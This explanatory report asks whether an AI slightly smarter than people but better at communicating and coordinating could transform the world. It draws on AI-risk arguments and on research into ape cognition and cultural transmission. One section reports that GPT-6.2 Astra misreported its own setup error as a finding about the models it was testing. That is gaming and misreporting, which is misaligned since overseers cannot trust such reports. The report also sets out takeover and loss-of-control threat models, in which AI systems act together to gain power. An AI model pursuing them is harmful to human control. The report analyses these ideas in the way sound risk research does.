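# Could a slightly superhuman AI with better communication and coordination drive sweeping change?

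## What is the question, and what counts as a small gap?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could come to exceed human ability by a little or a great deal, and the best-known writers on its dangers have mostly assumed a great deal. Human history is the reason to take a small margin seriously. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) traced humanity's dominant position on the planet to a "modest advantage in general intelligence" over other animals. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. On Bostrom's account, this advantage led people to develop language, technology and complex social organization, and it compounded because each generation built on the achievements of the one before. If he is right, an AI only somewhat more capable than people might set off comparable changes, especially if many copies of it could share knowledge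 and work together better than people do.

Sweeping change means change in technology, the economy or the distribution of power comparable to the farming or industrial revolutions. An economy that grew a percentage point or two faster would not qualify. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in size among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. By these estimates, growth sped up roughly 250-fold at the first transition and 140-fold at the second, and a third of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this extrapolation, which seems wise with only two transitions to go on.

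### Which advantage did the work?

"Modest" is ambiguous here. In the preface, Bostrom applies it to the human advantage in general intelligence, but a few pages later he writes that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to "a great leap in cognitive ability". The two passages are easiest to reconcile if the brain changed a little and what people could do with it changed a lot. According to Bostrom, people can consequently think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations far better than any other species. Only the last two require other people. Such accumulation is usually called cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

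In this report, the intelligence gap is the difference in general intelligence between two individual minds, leaving aside what each has learned from others. Collective ability is what a group can do together, which depends on its size, its members and how well they share and divide work. A small intelligence gap could accompany an enormous difference in collective ability. That may be true of humans and apes, though researchers dispute how small the gap between one human and one ape is.

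In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) credits brains with social organization and accumulated technical and scientific advances, and says brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. In one sense this must be true, since language needs a brain that can support it, but it doesn't tell us which of the brain's capacities mattered most. Working out a solution and passing it on accurately are different skills, and an AI might beat people at one but not the other.

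The same ambiguity runs through the most common argument from human history to AI risk, the "second species argument". Katja Grace and colleagues set it out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
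2. If another "species" comes along that surpasses humans in those abilities, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made that future worth having will be lost.
3. AI will be that species.
4. So humans will lose control over the future to AI.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, and "cognitive abilities" is a broad term. AI Impacts lists some obvious problem cases. A calculator is better at sums than anyone alive but doesn't dominate anyone. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to say in what sense they have dominated them. For a small gap, the most important objection is that human dominance may come less from individual minds than from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artifacts.

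That objection is usually given as a reason to worry less, but it can also be a reason to worry more. If communication gave humans their advantage over other animals, an AI that was brilliant in isolation would have less of an advantage than the argument supposes. But an AI that was barely more intelligent than humans and much better at communicating might have the same advantage over us that we had over other animals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* words the first premise differently, crediting human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities". (Coordination is getting many agents to act towards one result without working at cross purposes.) That wording accommodates much of the objection, although the list still includes it as a counterargument.

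The two readings have different implications when the intelligence gap is small. If the advantage came from individual intelligence, a slightly smarter AI gets a slight advantage, and better communication adds only some convenience. If it came from communication and coordination, the size of the intelligence gap hardly matters. Bostrom's sentence suggests an intermediate view, in which intelligence made language possible and language then compounded the advantage.

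Supporters of the argument have seldom had to choose, because they have had a large gap in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by AI Impacts, posed what he named the "gorilla problem" for machines with "substantially greater intelligence" than ours. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom said a superintelligent agent would be much better than people at anticipating threats and planning around them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". Richard Ngo's 2020 version is the most useful for a small gap, because it concerns AIs that surpass people at the particular tasks by which people maintain and exert control. That condition is narrower than being smarter, and an AI could in principle meet it with a modest lead at those tasks.

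### Faster, more, better

Bostrom's distinction between three possible forms of superintelligence helps define the question. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains them with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do mental tasks that people in practice cannot, however much time they have. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between other animals and humans.

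An AI that is slightly superhuman and very well coordinated has a small edge in quality and a potentially huge one as a collective. But collectives do best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and communication between the parts adds overhead. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one. Organizations can also be slow. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, the chain reacts no faster than the employee at the door. The chain used its superior intelligence earlier, to design the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months.

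Bostrom responds to such limits by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The three forms are good at different tasks now, but each could eventually build the others, so in the long run they can achieve the same things. For example, a large enough collective of middling minds could design a better mind. The starting form therefore matters less over decades than over a year or two.

Some of the digital advantages that Bostrom lists are directly relevant to the collective form. An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set by training that anyone with access can copy exactly. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. Copying a trained expert would be easy. The copies might share goals because they are copies, and some kinds of AI could share memories directly. Human groups have no counterpart to any of this, and their copying fidelity, the accuracy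 with which a skill or idea passes from one mind to another, is much lower.

Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued in the discussion below it about whether adding minds, or connecting them better, produces more. One commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 while the number of scientists rose by about as much, leaving total output flat. The commenter blamed organization, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easy discoveries. The commenter had not published the counts, so they are weak evidence. The disagreement still matters for AI, because minds that share knowledge better could gain enormously if attention and organization are the bottleneck, but would gain much less if the remaining problems are just hard.

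### Change, influence and takeover

Writers who ask whether AI could transform the world often conflate three different events, and a different size of advantage would be enough for each.

The least demanding kind of sweeping change is rapid change that people direct. Companies and governments use AI, technology and the economy advance very fast, and people still decide what goals these changes serve. The AIs need no advantage in a contest with humans. Systems that matched skilled workers, cost less and ran in large numbers could bring this about. The results might still be terrible. Two of the arguments that AI Impacts lists don't depend on AI disobeying people. One is that AI could give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic. The other is that AI could speed up the invention of harmful technologies and widen access to them.

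AIs could also gain large influence as a group without anyone seizing power. AI Impacts calls one version of this "loss of control via inferiority". AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people hand them most decisions, and eventually people are no longer in control. A smaller advantage might be enough. Where firms compete, a manager might prefer an AI's judgment for a small edge, if that edge was dependable and covered the whole job. But people already own software that is far better than they are at many decisions, and it has not disempowered them. They also manage to live alongside companies that are more competent than any individual, partly because those companies have to compete for customers. The comparison with companies is reassuring only if the AIs compete too. If thousands of instances lean the same way on the same questions, a customer gains little by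 switching from one to another, even if none of them is especially clever.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes. AI Impacts describes a route in which people build AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent enough to gain power. Takeover requires the largest advantage, because people would resist with armies, control of the electricity supply and probably other AIs. It also requires the AIs to want control and act together to get it, which no amount of ability provides. One objection on the list is that competence is only one form of power and may not beat all the others. Another is that powerful states have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonized countries eventually became independent.

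These thresholds can change. If people had already put AIs in charge of much of the economy and government, the AIs would need a smaller advantage to take the rest. A gap too small for takeover in one year might be large enough ten years later, even if the AIs themselves hadn't changed.

### Why "slightly superhuman" fits no real system well

A slightly superhuman AI is somewhat better than the most capable person at most mental work, but still comparable. This definition implies a single level of ability across tasks, but the abilities of late 2026 systems are very uneven.

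In mathematics, AI models are already more than slightly superhuman. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* in November that Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred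 their own output to better human work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65%. Graders check each piece of work against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. A score of 65% doesn't make a model equivalent to two-thirds of an employee, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a person still has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

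Epoch's standard may be partly a matter of house style, and a great mathematician might also fail some of these tasks in the first week. That is a fair defense of the cluttered chart Fable 5.1 produced when asked to match Epoch's designs, but not of mistaking one's own setup error for a discovery. AI agents also struggle with work outside Epoch. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a best result of 15.8%, from the earlier Claude Fable 5. The best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%, so the weak areas are improving quickly, but from a low base.

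People who use the models describe the same unevenness. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's published scholarship and annotated the poems from it, work that Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate, but the model did not detect that it was joyless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. The models are generally strongest on clearly defined tasks and weakest on those that require judgment about what is worth doing.

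So the gap between a current AI and a person varies by kind of work, and sometimes the person is ahead. If we averaged these gaps into one number, we would call a system "slightly superhuman" when it is far better than people at proofs and worse than a competent employee at planning a study. How much the weaknesses matter depends on the outcome in question. When people direct the change, they can make up for an AI's bad judgment and still benefit from its mathematics, but AIs attempting a takeover would have nobody to make up for their bad judgment.

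The intelligence gap is also hard to measure because, by definition, it excludes what each mind has learned from others. Nobody can separate that out for a model that acquired most of its abilities from human writing. Its test scores reflect both its own intelligence and several thousand years of accumulated human culture. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any educated adult who is tested alongside an ape.

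## How large is the mental gap between humans and other apes?

Testing children before they start school is one way to limit what culture adds to a comparison with apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same battery of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year. The apes lived in close contact with people, in sanctuaries and a care center in Africa and Indonesia. None of the children or apes had seen the tests before.

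The battery had 16 tasks and took each participant three to five hours. Ten tasks concerned the physical world. For example, participants had to track a hidden reward as it moved, judge which of two quantities was larger, or use a stick to reach something. The other six concerned other people. Participants had to copy a solution that an experimenter had demonstrated, use communicative cues to find a reward, point to one themselves, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

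Herrmann and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human ability. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task. If humans are special mainly in how they learn from and communicate with others, the children should have been level with the apes on physical tasks and well ahead on social ones. The share of correct answers was as follows:

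| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (others' goals and perceptions) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues saw this as strong support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and understanding their minds, and that these skills appear early in childhood. Children use them to absorb what their group knows, including its language and later its mathematics, and this makes them much better at thinking in general. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively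 human mental skills. The intelligence gap between humans and chimpanzees would start small, and most of the difference between adults of the two species would come from what humans learn from other people.

### How equal is equal?

The tie on physical tasks depends on one causality task, using a stick as a tool, which consisted of a single trial. Only 23% of the children succeeded at it, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85% against 61%), so the two groups were level on causality overall. Without the stick task, the children's causality score would be about 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%, and the children would lead on physical tasks as a whole by roughly 73% to 67%.

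The social result also depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstrated solution, which accounts for a third of the social score even though each participant had only three tries at it. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. On one of the remaining tasks, pointing to a cup to get the reward inside, the apes did as well as the children. So the evidence that children have a general social advantage is weaker than the average scores suggest, but the evidence that they are better at copying is very strong.

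Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged the pattern in the causality tasks. As an alternative interpretation, they suggested that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

The test battery may also be too coarse to measure the gap. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys scored largely like apes on the same tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish chimpanzees from monkeys or ravens, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers doesn't prove that the two are very close.

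### Toddlers, testers and cages

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children were two and a half. The researchers chose toddlers deliberately, but humans mature slowly, so a general advantage that develops at four would not be visible at two. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) therefore compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes had not improved. On social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and their lead grew.

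This is the order we should expect if social skills come first and improve everything else. But it doesn't show that social skills caused the later lead on physical tasks, because a general capacity that grew rapidly between ages two and four could also have produced it. Since children soon pull ahead, the tie Herrmann and colleagues found on physical tasks is temporary, and their study doesn't prove that humans and chimpanzees have equal physical reasoning.

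The primatologist Frans de Waal raised another objection in the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. The testers were human, so the apes, unlike the toddlers, had to deal with another species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that this mattered much. They had also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes.

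Upbringing is a harder problem. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reviewed nine well-known comparisons of apes with children, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. In all nine, the apes took the tests in cages and the children did not. The children had also grown up in families who pointed at things, handed things over and looked at what they were talking about, whereas most of the apes came from institutions. In an older experiment the review cites, on using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, the apes as a group did worse than the children, but the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well. In another experiment, researchers placed food six meters from apes and toys less than two meters from infants, then concluded that only the infants would communicate from a distance. When Leavens and others put food at similar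 distances from 166 chimpanzees, about half signaled without moving closer, as did about half of the infants in the original experiment.

Two apes are a very small sample, and the criticism shows only that the comparisons were unfair, not that fair ones would find no gap. Tomasello and Call (2008), answering similar criticism from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, wrote that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer mental skills than wild ones, and some evidence of the opposite, especially from apes raised by humans. But if living with people makes apes better at these tests, some of the toddlers' lead may also come from living with people.

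Comparisons between orphaned and mother-reared apes don't settle the matter either. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* found that the two groups differed on physical tasks but not on social ones. But neither group grew up as a human child does. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* cites evidence that infant chimpanzees in enriched nursery care developed better social skills than those in standard care. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a later paper in the dispute, argues that neither captive nor wild research should be dismissed entirely, but that nobody should treat the performance of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

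My best reading of this would be easy to overstate in either direction, so it helps to separate the tasks.

Daily experience of pointing could explain much of the children's lead in understanding gestures. It would need to have a much larger effect to explain why 86% of the children's attempts at copying succeeded, compared with only 10% of the chimpanzees'.

### The rival account: a bigger channel

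Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a greater capacity to process information, rather than any special social skill, made humans different. This capacity is the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They write that evolution doubled it, and that language, tool-making, mathematics and understanding other minds all followed from the increase.

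Much of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence comes from tasks that have nothing to do with other people. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials on average to get this right 90% of the time. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. To tell sequences apart with the same accuracy, people needed 30 trials and macaques needed 400. Monkeys' memory for a series of items fades about three times as fast as people's. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that researchers who credit humans with a special ability to learn grammar or infer what others are thinking must first rule out these basic differences, and usually haven't.

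Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in amount could become a difference in kind. Suppose a learner sees the letters A and B alternating. Neither AB nor ABA contains a complete repetition, so a mind that can hold only three letters will never notice the pattern in ABAB. They generalized this with a model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a given sequence. Unless that program is shorter than the sequence itself, there is no rule to discover and the learner can only memorize. Short sequences generally had no shorter program, and rules became discoverable only when the learner could hold more than four or five items. Analogies have the same requirement, since "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms.

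They also cite a result from computer science. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of the input, it can recognize only "regular" languages, meaning patterns that a fixed number of memory states can handle. It cannot check that a string of As is followed by equally many Bs, because that takes a running count. Human languages seem to need more, for example to nest one clause inside another. The result is suggestive, but it concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer, and every brain has a fixed size. The argument from four items bears more directly on apes.

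On this account, language depends on capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that gave a bonobo and a child similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put the coke in the water", which requires some grasp of word order. But he had trouble with requests that required him to keep two objects in mind at once, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

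They explain copying in the same way. Learning by watching is harder than working at one's own pace because the learner has to take in information at the demonstrator's pace. In one puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third.

### How to tell them apart

Each account fits one result poorly. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three. That fits the two-year-olds' tie with apes on physical tasks, but not their large lead on social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that watching others is more demanding, but they concede that researchers have rarely compared how fast different species learn alone and from others.

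The cultural intelligence hypothesis doesn't easily explain the results with the wooden objects. A child looking for the odd one out isn't copying anyone, yet learns about ten times faster than a chimpanzee. A defender could reply that three-year-olds already have language, and that having a word for "different" helps. Chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" do better at reasoning about relations, which gives this reply some support. By the time children are old enough to take most of these tests, their culture has already changed how they think.

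A better experiment would vary the number of things to keep in mind separately from whether the task is social. Apes and very young children with similar upbringings would try a social task with one simple step and a physical task with four connected steps. If the apes are limited by how much they can keep in mind, they should manage the social task and fail the physical one. If they are limited by social skill, they should have more trouble with the social task than its simplicity would suggest. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose roughly half of this experiment, which is to test whether the ability to learn complex rules of any kind depends on how many items a learner can represent at once. Researchers would also need to measure this capacity independently, because otherwise saying that the apes lacked it would only restate that they failed. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that direct measurement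 is difficult.

Both accounts may be partly right. In one version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at solving problems alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this in zoos and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. But Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, notes the paradox that animals able to copy a solution have less need to work one out. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines*, find the hypothesis of limited use because they think a good theory should cover every species with general intelligence.

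The disagreement matters for an AI only slightly more intelligent than people, because only the cultural account treats communication as an advantage separate from intelligence. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, apes could not have had human communication without something like a human capacity for information, and humans gained the two advantages together.

### Do chimpanzees have better memories?

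In one famous experiment, young chimpanzees seemed to outperform people on a memory task. Tetsuro Matsuzawa and a colleague at Kyoto University tested three young chimpanzees, their mothers and nine university students. Numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu could do this with five numerals after seeing them for about a fifth of a second, and none of the students came close to matching him. Matsuzawa said in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* that young chimpanzees had better working memory for numerals than human adults. According to VOA, he has also suggested that people don't need such a memory because they have language.

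But Ayumu had practiced extensively, and the students had not practiced at all. Two people matched him after other researchers gave them practice, and in a separate experiment two practiced students did substantially better than he had. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe tests of chimpanzees that had trained for a year, at 50 trials a session and four sessions a week. The chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five items, but with six they scored 65%, compared with 80% for people. The task may not measure memory alone, because such short exposures also test perception, according to the psychologist Herbert Roitblat in Science News' *Chimp Champ*.

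Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* rejects the claim that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. It cites a 2022 review that puts chimpanzees' working memory at about two items, give or take one, which is fewer than human adults can hold. That conclusion seems right. Ayumu is still evidence that a chimpanzee can come close to people on a narrow task after enough training, but his performance is no reason to think humans gave up a better memory for language.

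### Children without language

Children who grew up without language provide only weak evidence for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. In the famous cases, the children usually remained far behind others even after years of teaching, as the hypothesis would lead us to expect of people who had absorbed little human culture. But they had typically also gone without affection, company and adequate food, and lacking any of these can harm a developing brain. Some may have had disabilities before their isolation, which could even have been why their families abandoned or hid them. There are also very few cases, the records are often poor, and nobody tested the children beforehand.

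Deaf children in hearing families that don't sign are a better comparison, because many of them have loving homes but little access to language. They still see people use tools, follow customs and gesture to one another, so we can learn something from them about what language adds to a mind, but not what a human would be like without culture.

### A less sharp boundary

Many researchers had thought that human culture differed from that of other animals because only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented alone. In 2024, two experiments cast doubt on this. In one, bumblebees failed to open a two-step puzzle box by themselves, but some learned to do it from bees that researchers had trained. In the other, chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia had a puzzle box for three months without solving it, and several then learned the solution from trained chimpanzees. The experiments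 show that these animals can learn a skill they could not have invented alone, but since people supplied the solution in both cases, they do not show that the animals would build up a series of such skills in the wild.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in the same year that the usual definition of human uniqueness is therefore wrong. In their view, other animals' cultures also accumulate, but human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. People keep finding new ways to build on what they already have, whereas other species' traditions seem to reach a limit.

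Language has a similar problem. In 2025, researchers who had recorded wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo reported that the animals combine calls compositionally, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. In some combinations, one call appeared to modify the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer". Many linguists had regarded this kind of combination as a mark of human language, although two calls are far simpler than a sentence.

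These results fit Cantlon's view, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, that the psychological differences between humans and other primates are a matter of degree. They are also compatible with the cultural account if small differences in how well animals learn from one another can determine whether a culture stalls or keeps growing.

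## How can slightly better copying between minds make a large difference?

A culture grows only if it gains skills faster than it loses them, and better copying slows the losses. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) uses a computer simulation to compare the effects of better copying and greater inventiveness.

Lewis and Laland's imaginary group starts with two of ten possible simple skills. In each of 5,000 successive events, the group invents another of the simple skills, combines two skills it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Lewis and Laland tried many probabilities for these events. Less useful skills are more likely to be lost. The rate of loss represents copying fidelity, because a skill that people copy badly dies out sooner.

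The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of the number, complexity and usefulness of the skills the group ended up with. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification 10%. These figures overlap because raising one rate meant lowering others. Inventing simple skills more often had no significant effect. Culture built up only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it became far richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%.

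That threshold is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if more than half of the events are losses, the group loses skills faster than it gains them by every other route combined. Lewis and Laland therefore also let the four rates vary independently, and loss still mattered most. A more serious limitation is that the simulation doesn't include individuals copying each other. They took the link between copying and loss from separate mathematical work, and noted that no data existed on how faithfully different species typically pass on skills.

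### Why halving the errors doubles the life of a skill

In the simplest version of that mathematics, each person who has a skill teaches one successor, who learns it with probability *p*. The skill certainly exists in the first generation. It reaches the second with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the average number of generations it lasts is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

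With *p* = 0.90, a skill lasts 10 generations on average. With 0.95 it lasts 20, and with 0.99 it lasts 100. A small improvement in a teacher's success rate, from 90% to 95%, halves the failure rate and so doubles how long the skill lasts on average. Richard Ngo uses the same example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how abruptly AI might improve. When a skill lasts longer, people also have more time to improve it or combine it with others.

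*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) shows how hard it is to maintain a skill that everyone learns from a single imperfect teacher. Even a 99% success rate only delays the loss, and being useful is rarely enough to save the skill. With a success rate of 90% (*p* = 0.9), the skill would have to lengthen its owners' survival by more than 11% to persist at all, and by 111% for nine people in ten to have it. Rediscovery could also keep it at nine in ten, but 47% of those who failed to learn it from a teacher would have to work it out alone, and a skill that easy would hardly need to be passed on.

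Learning from several people changes the result. Suppose that each learner tries *n* teachers chosen at random, and that a share *x* of the older generation has the skill. The share in the next generation is then

1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ.

In a large population, the skill can persist indefinitely if *p* × *n* is greater than 1. With two teachers, *p* has to exceed 0.5. The share of people with the skill then stays constant from one generation to the next at (2*p* − 1)/*p*², which is zero at *p* = 0.50, 33% at 0.55 and 56% at 0.60. In a small population, chance eventually wipes out any skill, but Enquist and colleagues found that a slight rise in *p* could take a skill from "short lived to virtually immortal".

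In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children copied a demonstrated solution 86% of the time and chimpanzees 10%. As a rough illustration, if skills passed between generations at those rates, two teachers would be more than enough for the children, while the chimpanzees would need more than ten. The real difference must be smaller, because three tries at a strange task are a poor measure of what a young chimpanzee learns by watching its mother for years, and wild chimpanzees do have traditions. Lewis and Laland cite a count of 39.

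People don't copy especially faithfully either. Enquist and colleagues judged that a fidelity of 0.9 is rare in human culture, so most of our skills probably survive because we can learn them from more than one person. Better communication can help because clearer explanations raise *p* and contact with more people raises *n*.

If better copying brings such large rewards, why haven't other species evolved it? One explanation, from *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), is that crude copying works well when skills are simple and problems are easy, and the conditions that favor accurate copying are harder to meet. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, adds that copying is of little use until somebody knows something worth copying. In its simulations, brains, groups and ways of learning evolve together. When social learning was already widespread,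 cumulative culture could arise under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. When most individuals started out learning alone, fidelity had to be close to 100%. The paper acknowledges that these figures may be too high because the simulation's assumptions were deliberately unfavorable to social learning.

A species that gets past this point can keep accumulating knowledge, because more knowledge supports larger groups and favors brains that are better at learning from others, which adds to the knowledge. People have also used culture to make their copying more accurate. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn mostly by watching, explicit instruction is more common among pastoralists, and compulsory schooling was a response to the Industrial Revolution. An AI trained on human writing doesn't have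 the problem of getting started, because it begins with a great deal worth copying.

### How many learners does a skill need?

The arithmetic so far treats a skill as something a person either has or lacks. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich wanted to know when a skill gets better or worse over time. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, measures skill on a scale, such as how straight an arrow someone can make, and assumes that learning works as follows:

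1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
2. Copiers typically fall short of that person by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. Copiers also vary, by an amount β (beta), because they make different guesses and mistakes. A few end up better than the person they copied.
4. The best of these *N* copiers is the model for the next generation.

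Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If the most common level of skill is *m*, the average is *m* + 0.577β, and the best of *N* people can be expected to reach *m* + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common level in the next generation is α below that. Subtracting the old level *m* from the new one leaves the average change per generation:

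change = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the group's gain from having many people try and then copying the luckiest or cleverest of them. *N* counts only people who can learn from one another, so a large population split into isolated villages has a small *N*.

Suppose that β is 1 and that a slight improvement in teaching reduces α from 7 to 6. The change per generation is then:

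| Learners in contact (*N*) | α = 7 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.43 | +0.57 |
| 800 | +0.26 | +1.26 |
| 8 billion | +16.4 | +17.4 |

In a group of 400 learners, the improvement in copying is enough to turn the skill's decay into growth. Henrich's formula puts the smallest group that can sustain a skill at e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 616 people when α is 7 and 227 when it is 6. Contact between groups can have the same effect. If two isolated groups of 400 start to learn from each other, *N* becomes 800 and the skill grows instead of decaying, even though nobody has become better at copying.

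Among 8 billion learners, the same improvement raises growth by only about 6%. This case is only an illustration, because Henrich had groups of hundreds or thousands in mind, and nobody can find and copy the best of 8 billion people. The Gumbel curve also becomes implausible at this size, because it puts the best person nearly 18 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 6.4 on an ordinary bell curve. Henrich checked that a logistic curve leads to the same qualitative conclusions, but its upper tail is just as long.

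A small gain in copying therefore decides whether a skill grows or decays near the threshold, but has only a modest effect far above it. Even a civilization as large as ours can be near the threshold for some skills, because every skill has its own α and a large, well-connected population can take on skills that a small one could never sustain. By the same formula, a skill with an α of 24 would slowly decay even among 8 billion learners, at −0.62 per generation, while one with an α of 23 would grow at +0.38. Better copying might add little to our carpentry but still determine whether we can sustain our most difficult techniques.

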